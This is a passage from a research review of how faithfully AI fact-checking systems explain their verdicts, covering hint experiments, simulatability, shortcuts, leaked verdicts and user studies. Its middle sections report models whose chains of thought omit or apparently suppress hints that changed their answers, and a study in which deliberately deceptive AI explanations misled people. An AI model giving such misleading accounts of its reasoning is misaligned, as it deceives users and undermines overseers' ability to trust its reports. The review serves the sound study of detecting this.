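|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 31–37% | 8–10% |
| CoS-E | 49–59% | not possible |
| ComVE | 43–52% | 23–40% |

These figures count only detected failures, so an explanation that passed could still be unfaithful. On e-SNLI, only 39% to 45% of the explanations could be turned into a new input, so the 8% to 10% that failed are about a fifth of those tested.

The four designs differed in whether one model or two produced the label and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was written for a given label. No design was consistently more faithful than the others. On ComVE, for example, the joint models did worse than the separate ones when the input was rebuilt, while on e-SNLI they did slightly better. In these separate designs, the model that predicts the label also reads the explanation, which Kotonya and Toni's system doesn't do, but this link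 evidently does little to guarantee a faithful explanation.

All of these models were versions of T5-base, a small language model by current standards.

### Hints that go unmentioned

For larger models, researchers often insert a hint instead of a word. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the cues.

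In fact-checking, a hint might be a note such as "I'm fairly sure this one is false." Suppose the model answers "supported" without the note and "refuted" with it. If its written reasoning then covers only the evidence, that reasoning omits the note that changed the verdict.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out a hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't a sign that the model has reported what changed its answer.

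Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, 53.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted the results better than its size did.

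A keyword search found acknowledgments of a hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence of a hint and then suppress it, but a short answer may also simply leave out most of what a long chain of thought contains. Either way, readers of a fact-check are less likely to see the acknowledgment, because the justification they are shown is normally the final answer.

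These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of classifying them gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also makes a more basic objection, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If the hint is a note saying that a claim is false, for instance, it might lead a model to reread a sentence it had passed over, and that sentence might then decide the verdict. A chain of thought that cited the sentence but not the note would be incomplete, but the reason it gave would be a real one.

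Hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without hints. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that most earlier tests check only for failures. Such tests become less useful as models improve, because more capable models are harder to trick or catch in reasoning errors. The tests also don't measure what an explanation gets right. Mayne and colleagues instead measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict the model's answers in similar cases.

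1. A model judges a case, such as whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. A second model predicts how the first will judge the similar case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model judges the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

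The rise in accuracy is the simulatability gain. Because there is less room for improvement when the predictions are already good, the researchers also divide the gain by the largest one possible:

```
gain            = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without
normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)
```

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 points and the normalized gain is 8/30, or 27%.

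The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalized gains of 11% to 36.5%. So for the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations written by other models, which bears directly on systems with a separate summarizer. They chose models that had given the same answer as the original model. These models' explanations were less useful for prediction than the original model's own, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some access to their own workings that an outsider lacks.

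Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

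This kind of test could expose the Halvik model's mistake. Its justification says that the library "has lent books every year since 1921, so it did not close in 2019". Someone who reads this would expect the model also to refute the claim that the library closed in 2019 if the library had opened that year and lent books ever since. The model would instead answer "supported", because the years would match. But the test would need to include that case, since most similar cases would not reveal the mistake.

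Most of the study's data came from tables with a handful of features per case. An explanation of such a case can name the two or three features that mattered, and it's clear how a similar case differs. It's harder to say what counts as a similar case when a claim has three web pages of evidence, and nobody has shown that the gains are as large for such claims.

These findings are consistent with the hint experiments. A model's explanation could describe its usual criteria well enough to help people predict its verdicts, yet omit that a user's opinion had influenced one of them.

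### Why the tests disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they want to know different things. Cheah and colleagues distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. In the first sense, an explanation is faithful if it names the factors that influenced the decision, which the insertion test checks. In the second, it is faithful if the decision depends on it, so that changing the text changes the answer. A justification written after the verdict could be faithful in the first sense but can't be in the second. A chain of thought could determine the answer but omit a hint that shaped the reasoning from the start.

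Even tests of the second kind disagree. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, compared these five and one other:

| What the researchers change | If the reasoning is faithful, the answer should |
|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | change |
| Put a mistake in one step and let the model continue | change |
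| Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | change |
| Reword the first part, keeping its meaning, and let the model continue | stay the same |
| Make the model "unlearn" the knowledge behind a step | change |

The first four tests change only the text, while unlearning changes the model's parameters. The sixth test, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the reasoning.

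Earlier studies had applied several tests to the same texts and found that the results conflicted. Sun and colleagues trained models to do well on one test, then measured the effect on their other scores. For each question, a model wrote several chains of thought. The researchers ranked these by their scores on one test and trained the model to write texts more like the highest-ranked one. If all the tests measured the same property, improving one score should improve the rest.

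Training on one of the four tests that alter the text improved the score on another only some of the time, in 45 of 72 comparisons on a set of science questions and 51 of 72 on a set of logic puzzles. Training on the added-mistake test made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the tests: the rewording test rewards a model for not reacting to harmless changes in the text, while the other three reward it for reacting to changes. A model trained to react may start reacting to harmless changes too.

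Training on the unlearning test improved scores on the other tests more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. But many of the changes were small, and the three models had at most 8 billion parameters each. Sun and colleagues also don't claim that any of the tests is valid. Nobody knows the true reasons behind a large model's answer, so the tests can't be checked against them.

The closest substitute is a pair of models that differ in a known way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several new measures on two models that differed in how well they verbalized what had influenced them. All the measures distinguished the two models, but one ranked them in the wrong order.

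In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that tests like these show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues add in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and that removing a comma can change an answer. A verdict that flips when a word is inserted might therefore have flipped because the model is unstable, not because of what the word means. Running each version several times, and comparing the results with those from edits that don't change the meaning, would help to tell these causes apart.

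Test results may also not apply to the version of a model that people use, because companies often compress models by storing their parameters less precisely (quantization). *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested how quantization affects explanations, using several datasets, including one of health fact-checks. Faithfulness scores fell by up to 3.9% on average, and larger models held up better. The loss was modest but varied enough between settings that the researchers recommend testing the compressed model itself.

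### Explaining uncertainty with CLUE

If a model's explanations don't reliably describe what influenced it, developers can try to find the influences first and then have the model write about them. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* presents a method called CLUE that does this for a model's uncertainty about a verdict. CLUE measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probabilities of the three verdicts are similar. Probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give an entropy of 1.10, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11.

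CLUE finds pairs of phrases, and a separate language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three strongest pairs go into the prompt for the fact-checking model, which generates its verdict first and then an explanation of its uncertainty, with or without attention steering.

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random words and measured how much each one changed the entropy. They then calculated the correlation between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentioned the word. The ranges cover three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters:

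| Method | HealthVer (health claims) | DRUID (claims from fact-checking) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −0.105 to −0.028 | −0.130 to −0.080 |
| CLUE | 0.005 to 0.007 | 0.014 to 0.089 |
| CLUE with steering | 0.020 to 0.033 | 0.098 to 0.102 |

With the ordinary prompt, explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference. CLUE reversed this, but even a correlation of 0.1 is very weak. The correlation may be weak partly because CLUE takes its phrases from one attention head in the model's last layer. In the same group's study of highlights, attention from the last layer was a poor indicator of which source a model had used.

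Twelve people ranked explanations from CLUE's two versions and the ordinary prompt on 40 claims. An explanation from CLUE came first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% for helpfulness. Random ranking would have put one first about 67% of the time, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE.

### Guiding the text with highlights

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, built highlights into the model that writes the explanation. They trained a model to predict labels and used its attention weights to choose the highlights, which are important words, word pairs or phrase pairs. They turned these into a graph that links the words that belong together. A second model writes both the label and the explanation, using an extra layer that passes information along these links.

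The researchers used random insertions to test the method, which they call G-Tex. These are results for T5-large, with the best kind of highlight for each dataset:

| Dataset and model | Explanation omits the word, among cases where the label changed | Unfaithful explanations found, among all cases |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, ordinary training | 47.7% | 17.7% |
| e-SNLI, G-Tex | 33.3% | 10.1% |
| ComVE, ordinary training | 92.4% | 69.0% |
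| ComVE, G-Tex | 90.5% | 57.5% |

Yuan and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the largest improvement in the study was 12.2 points, for another model on ComVE. That column can improve because explanations mention the decisive word more often or because insertions change fewer labels, and on ComVE the second accounted for most of the improvement. Dividing one column by the other shows that insertions changed the label in about 75% of cases with ordinary training and 63% with G-Tex. When the label did change, the explanation still left out the decisive word nine times out of ten. On e-SNLI, the explanations themselves clearly improved.

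The design also has a gap, because the highlights come from the first model while the label and explanation come from the second. The second model receives the highlights and may well use them, but they show what mattered in the first model.

### Training models to disclose influences

Cheah and colleagues trained directly for faithfulness with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model outputs that earn a reward. For each question, they inserted a word or phrase and compared the model's answers with and without it. The model earned the reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or omitted one that hadn't.

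In one of their examples, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose it answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" if the question says Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

Before training, two 8-billion-parameter models had Phi-CCT scores near zero. After training, their scores reached up to 0.66 on the kinds of questions used in training and up to 0.69 on datasets not used in training. The researchers also checked for cheating, such as copying long stretches of the prompt to include the inserted word, and found no sign that it explained the gains.

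Cheah and colleagues also used ordinary supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to do so about equally well, with a correlation above 0.66, but they still didn't mention those influences when they explained their decisions. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, which may be why models need the other kind of training, which produced both.

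*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) starts from a different test, which checks whether an observer can predict a model's answers from its explanation. The paper's simulator, a language model, receives a question, the explained model's answer and explanation, and a changed version of the question, then predicts that model's new answer.

A model trained on a test may improve on that test and little else. Cheah and colleagues' reward is nearly the same as their measure, and Sun and colleagues found that gains on one test often don't carry over to another. Cheah and colleagues also found limited transfer between the skills they trained. Some models learned to disclose random inserted words, and others learned to disclose a user's opinion. Learning to disclose inserted words made Llama 3.1 slightly better at disclosing a user's opinion, but not the reverse,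 and Qwen3 showed no such transfer. A fact-checking model trained to disclose that the word "secretly" had changed its verdict might therefore still not disclose that a user's opinion had.

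## What do explanations show when the model is not comparing claim and evidence?

The Halvik model compares the claim with the evidence, although it makes the wrong comparison. Many other fact-checking models predict verdicts fairly well using shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that predict the label without any comparison of claim and evidence. An explanation can reveal that a model is using a shortcut, or it can hide this.

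### Verdicts from half the input

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained models on claims alone, on evidence alone, and on both. The claims came from PolitiFact and Snopes. The evidence was the text snippets from the top ten Google results for each claim, leaving out the site that had checked it. A model that reasons about a claim in light of the evidence should do best with both. These are the macro F1 scores:

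| Model and claims | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, PolitiFact | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| LSTM, PolitiFact | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| Random forest, PolitiFact | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| BERT, Snopes | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

On PolitiFact, BERT did clearly better when it received only the search results than when it also received the claim. The random forest, a simple classifier based on word counts, did slightly better with both, and the differences for BERT on Snopes were tiny. But a model that doesn't receive the claim can't compare it with the evidence, so any success must come from some signal in the search results themselves.

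Hansen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the claims "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". The same article about the Earth could serve as evidence for checking either claim. A model that uses only the evidence would then have to give both the same verdict, so it would get one wrong. Accuracy scores rarely reveal this, because the evidence in the dataset came from searching for each claim separately, which usually brought up different pages.

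The researchers also took the models trained on both claims and snippets and removed the snippets step by step. The random forest and the LSTM got much worse, but BERT's score barely changed even when all ten snippets were gone, so it was relying mostly on the claim. A highlight based on BERT's attention weights would still mark some snippet as the most important.

A model can also predict many labels from the claim alone. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims without evidence. It got 61.7% of the labels right, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The main reason was that annotators often added a negation when they altered Wikipedia sentences to make false claims. As a result, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" in the training data were in refuted claims.

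To test whether models rely on such phrases, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each of 239 FEVER examples. One set looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence: he played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence: he played only for the Giants |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | Refuted | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted |

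Each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a model can no longer predict the verdict from the claim's wording alone. Three models that had scored 81% to 86% on ordinary supported and refuted claims scored only 56% to 59% on the newly written pairs.

Models trained on FEVER can still use the evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scored 61.5% on FEVER from claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. On LIAR-PLUS and on MultiFC, the source of Hansen and colleagues' data, the model did better without evidence.

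The top-left cell of the Magic Johnson table is the ordinary FEVER example, and it is hard to explain honestly. Suppose a model predicts "refuted" because the claim contains "did not". A summary of the evidence would include the fact that Johnson played for the Lakers for 13 seasons, which is true and convincing but has nothing to do with why the model predicted "refuted". A highlight on "did not" would be faithful, but most readers would think the model had detected a conflict between those words and the evidence. Readers can see the shortcut only when the evidence changes and the verdict doesn't, or when the same two words are highlighted in one refuted claim after another.

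### Other people's verdicts in the evidence

In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, a follow-up with the same main title, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) suspected that models could predict a verdict from search results alone because they were "gut-checking", or reacting to the tone of the evidence. They removed some of the tone, for example by keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives. On Snopes, BERT then scored 0.046 higher in macro F1 with both claim and evidence than with evidence alone. On PolitiFact, evidence alone still gave better results whatever they removed. Tone may therefore explain some of the Snopes result, but something else was helping on PolitiFact.

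Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found that the evidence often contains a fact-checker's verdict, which the model may well be using instead of comparing claim and evidence. Leaving out the site a claim came from isn't enough to remove these verdicts, because other fact-checkers may have covered the same claim and other sites repeat their findings. One snippet in MultiFC reads "The Truth: The story is a hoax". Another, from Pinterest, calls a story about a country singer's will fake news.

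The researchers searched for web addresses and phrases typical of fact-checks and found leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. A manual check of 230 of the snippets flagged by the search confirmed that 84% were leaks. Of 100 claims where the search had found nothing, 32 also had leaked evidence.

They then trained BERT on the same PolitiFact data that Hansen and colleagues had used, adding the titles of the search results. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts:

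| Input | Claims with leaked evidence | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 59.2 | 23.0 |
| Claim and search results | 59.3 | 25.9 |

Adding the claim made almost no difference for claims with a leak. The two groups of claims have different mixes of labels, but leaks still mattered when the researchers tested the model on the same claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence.

A model that depends on leaks will struggle with new claims, because nobody has published a verdict yet. Sometimes no direct counter-evidence exists either. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had published a rebuttal until fact-checkers showed that the claim rested on a false assumption about the vaccines' ingredients. Of 75 false claims in the study, fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with evidence that directly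 contradicted the claim. For 49, they had to trace the claim to its source and show that the source was unreliable or didn't support it.

### A closer look at DeClarE's highlights

One of DeClarE's four published highlights concerns Senator Barbara Boxer's claim that "Fiorina's plan would mean slashing Social Security and Medicare". Boxer, a California Democrat, was running against the Republican Carly Fiorina in 2010. The highlighted passage comes from the *New York Times* website, and DeClarE's verdict is "false". Popat and colleagues write that highlighted words such as "barely true" and "sketchy evidence" help the system reach this verdict.

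The passage attributes its examples to a "mr adair", and its wording almost exactly matches an article by Bill Adair of PolitiFact, Adair (2010), *We rate the 2010 campaign Barely True*. The article's sentence about Boxer's claim is "But we found there was sketchy evidence to support that." PolitiFact had published its full check five days earlier, in Holan (2010), *Barbara Boxer says Carly Fiorina would penalize the elderly*, and rated the claim Barely True. PolitiFact renamed this rating "Mostly False" in 2011, and Popat and colleagues counted "mostly false" claims as false.

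The highlighted words therefore contain the same rating that DeClarE was supposed to predict. Popat and colleagues had removed all pages from PolitiFact and Snopes to avoid this kind of bias, but the *Times* page remained because it was on another site. Mediaite's *Breaking! Most Of This Year’s Campaign Claims Are ‘Barely True’* also reprinted Adair's text.

Two of the other passages also contain somebody's judgment of the claim. One, from the news site The Trace, repeats a statement about gun deaths among young African-American men that Hillary Clinton made in a presidential debate, and says that official data "confirms her assertion". The other is about the claim that the name of the soft drink TaB stood for "totally artificial beverage", and reports that Coca-Cola calls this story "completely untrue". Unlike the Boxer passage, both also give facts that bear on the claim, such as the share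 of deaths caused by guns. Coca-Cola's denial is ordinary evidence, since the company should know how it chose the name. Still, a model could get all three verdicts right from words of approval or rejection alone.

The fourth claim is that paper shredders can be dangerous to children and pets. Popat and colleagues say the highlighted words "reveal" and "documenting reports" helped DeClarE classify it as credible. Both would suit a report on almost any subject. Relying on them looks more like the gut-checking that Kelk and colleagues describe.

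These are only four hand-picked examples, and none comes with a deletion test. An engineer could test the Boxer example by keeping the passage and changing the claim to "There is little proof that Fiorina would slash Medicare." A model that compares claim and passage should predict "true", while one that relies on the phrase "barely true" would still predict "false".

Even so, the highlight gives a careful reader reason to be suspicious. A written summary of the same passage might read, "Fiorina has given few details of her plans for Social Security and Medicare, and her statements don't show that she would slash them." This agrees with the evidence and sounds like independent reasoning, but it leaves out "barely true", the one phrase that would show the reader where the verdict may have come from.

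### Language models that already know the answer

Language models have an additional shortcut, because they may have learned the answer in training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested whether models need the evidence they cite:

1. A model receives a claim and a list of sentences. It gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
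2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
3. They repeat this until they have deleted cited evidence four times.

A model that relies on its citations should switch to "not enough information". The table shows how much of each model's original accuracy on FEVER remained, so lower is better in the last two columns:

| Model | Original accuracy | Remaining after one deletion | Remaining after four |
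|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fact-checking training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, Llama first cited the sentence that says so. Without that sentence in the evidence, it gave the same verdict but cited an unrelated sentence. Other models sometimes cited nothing, or cited sentences that didn't exist. A reader who saw only Llama's second answer would get a correct verdict with a source, and would have to check the source to notice that it was irrelevant.

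The accuracy that remains after one sentence is deleted isn't all due to memory, because another sentence may support the same verdict. The 89% in the fifth row is also a little unfair to that model, because the researchers left out claims labeled "not enough information", so its training apparently never included a case where that was the right answer. The other models are small or older, and Qwen and Gemini did much better than Llama.

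The last row shows that training can fix the behavior. Deng and colleagues trained the model on two versions of each claim, one with the evidence and one without, and rewarded "not enough information" for the second. But this shows only that the model needs evidence to be present before it gives a verdict. It could still take the verdict from memory once it finds a relevant sentence. A better check would be to change what the sentence says, as in the earlier test that moved a football club's headquarters to Ankara.

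*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) looked for memorized answers by giving Qwen3-14B 2,554 real claims without evidence, first as written and then with people, places and dates replaced by placeholders. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model labeled true fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it judged with certainty that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine, and with equal certainty that "[GPE_1]" had not.

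Hiding names also removes information that a model needs to judge a claim. For comparison, Lu and Setiawan used GPT-2 XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before nearly all the claims were made. Unlike Qwen, it accepted more true claims without the names. GPT-2 XL is a very weak fact-checker, so the comparison is rough, but another recent model, phi-4, showed the same drop as Qwen.

Evidence published after a claim can also give a model hindsight. Qwen got 75.3% of verdicts right with no evidence, 78.2% with only the evidence that Lu and Setiawan could date to before the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence. The gap between the last two figures is partly due to missing evidence, because more than half of the claims had nothing that the researchers could date early enough. For the other claims, later evidence added 3.1 points. On a second dataset, where few pages were newer than the claims,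 it added nothing.

Language models also benefit from fact-checkers' comments. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, deleted the commentary by hand from PolitiFact articles on 2,982 claims, leaving the facts and about 82% of the text. Macro F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.20 for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.48 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.37 to 0.26 for Mistral 7B. Some of the deleted sentences had connected one fact with another, so the task also became harder for a model that does compare claim and evidence.

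Shukla and colleagues' own system writes questions about a claim, answers them and then gives a verdict with reasons. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B answered the questions from memory instead of from the evidence. Its macro F1 on the cleaned articles was 0.26 from memory and 0.38 with the evidence. In both cases the reader gets a list of questions and answers, and the list alone doesn't show which source the model used.

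### Which explanations would expose the shortcut?

Rules are the most likely to expose a shortcut, provided they produce the verdict. In the Michael White example, readers could see the bad rule. But if a text classifier supplies one of the facts a rule uses, the classifier could have copied a leaked verdict, and the rule would show only the resulting fact.

Attention highlights sometimes expose a shortcut, as the Boxer example suggests, but they are unreliable because they can't mark a memorized fact and because a network can use words that get almost no attention, as the pronoun experiments showed. Judging by LIME's results on FEVER, highlights based on deleting words from both the claim and the evidence should work better.

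Written summaries are the most likely to hide a shortcut, because a summarizer is designed to pick out facts that bear on the claim, and a cue such as "did not" or "barely true" isn't such a fact. Training data can make this worse. LIAR-PLUS omits the sentences that give away the rating, so a model trained on it sees few examples of explanations that mention someone else's verdict. Language models could in principle report relying on memory or on a published rating, but in the hint experiments they often failed to mention what had changed their answers.

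This ranking is based on examples and on separate studies of each method. To test it directly, researchers could plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and count how often each kind of explanation reveals it to readers.

A model can sensibly use another fact-checker's verdict when the claim has already been checked. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) recommends giving models high-quality fact-checks, because models perform well with a curated database of them. An honest justification for the Boxer verdict would then be that PolitiFact checked the claim in October 2010 and rated it Barely True.

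## Do these explanations help people judge claims?

An explanation can hide a model's shortcut and still help someone decide whether a claim is true. Ratings such as those for dEFEND's comments measure only how good an explanation looks, so they don't test this. Other studies do, by having people judge claims with and without explanations. The results depend on whether the model's verdict is right and whether people can see the evidence.

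### When the explanation is wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. The claims were hard because people had written them from Wikipedia to fool others. Some participants saw a ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) explanation that included a verdict. Others saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, the paragraphs and the explanation together, or two ChatGPT texts, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

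ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants judged claims correctly when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

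Over all claims, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read the explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong.

Someone who copied ChatGPT's verdict every time would have judged about 78% of the claims correctly, slightly more than the people who read its explanations. Those readers rejected 35% of the wrong verdicts, but they also rejected 13% of the right ones, which were far more common.

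When readers caught a mistake, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation described as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed the claim. A wrong explanation without a contradiction would be harder to catch, and newer models probably contradict themselves less often.

Showing people explanations both for and against a claim reduced their over-reliance on ChatGPT, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. For a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, one explanation listed him as third in career wins and the other as fifth. A reader without the source can't tell which number ChatGPT invented.

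Si and colleagues had no group that saw only ChatGPT's verdict, so their study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated how true headlines or trivia statements were, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Wrong verdicts shifted beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. Explanations whose reasons didn't support the verdict were less convincing.

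The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so those from an ordinary system might be less persuasive. One example in the paper is also mislabeled. The paper labels the claim "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the data contained more errors like this, some "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were correct.

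### With the evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to check in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 crowdworkers, not chosen for expertise, to assess eight claims from fact-checking sites. For each claim, a language model with 14 billion parameters gave a verdict and a certainty score. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims, and the score was below 50% for half.

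One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw a CLUE-generated explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. Everyone could open two short evidence documents in the same window. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Measure | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
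|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Said they had relied on the evidence | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Said they had relied on the explanation | 61% | 59% | 34% |

The explanations had more effect on what people read than on their decisions. People with a written explanation opened less of the evidence, but they were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Only three of the 208 participants opened no evidence. Whether participants used a verdict depended more on its certainty than on the type of explanation. They used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others.

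This result is more hopeful than Si and colleagues', but the two studies don't contradict each other. Si and colleagues' worst figure, 35%, comes from people who had an explanation but no evidence. Their participants also had to answer true or false, while those in the 2026 study could put off the decision by choosing more research. Two short excerpts are also easier to check than ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each.

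How a system presents its evidence probably matters too. In a 2025 question-answering study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues discuss, answers that listed sources were associated with less over-reliance. But participants opened the links only 22% to 28% of the time.

Sun, whose thesis includes the 2026 study, reports that participants accepted the AI's verdict in 50% of cases where they used the evidence and 64% of cases where they didn't. Participants may have turned to the evidence when they already had doubts, so this doesn't prove that it made them more critical.

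The study has other limits. It used only eight claims, two for each combination of right or wrong advice and high or low certainty, so one unusual claim could shift the results. The researchers also edited the explanations and told participants to assume that the evidence was reasonably reliable, without naming its sources. Some participants tried to guess a source's quality from whether it contained statistics.

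The study doesn't measure whether people judged the claims correctly, either. The researchers had planned to ask whether claims were true or false, but in early trials people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so they changed the question and added a five-minute limit. People apparently had little need for an explanation when the evidence was short and they had plenty of time.

The trust results are hard to interpret because at least one of the published figures looks like a mistake. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more also accepted its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43). But the published correlation is negative within each of the three groups. The groups had similar averages, so differences between them probably don't explain the reversal.

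### Highlights, comments and text compared

*XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim and Perrault, 2023) compared several kinds of explanation by asking 180 participants to judge 12 political headlines that an automated fact-checker had labeled true or false. One group saw only the label. The others also saw an attention highlight, a graphic in the style of LIME or SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), social media comments, or excerpts from news articles.

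On a scale from 1 to 4, people's agreement with the fact-checker averaged 3.24 with the label alone, 3.21 with attention highlights and 3.49 with SHAP. Of the five kinds of explanation, only SHAP raised agreement significantly above the label alone. None changed people's willingness to share the headlines.

All the explanations were mock-ups. Lim and Perrault gave the three graphical versions equivalent word scores, so SHAP's advantage over attention must come from how the graphic looked. SHAP's colors show which words count towards "true" and which towards "false", while an attention highlight uses a single color and shows only how much each word counts. Lim and Perrault measured agreement by comparing participants' answers with whether the headlines were true, which assumes that the fact-checker was always right, so the study can't show whether a clearer graphic would also have made people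 accept wrong labels.

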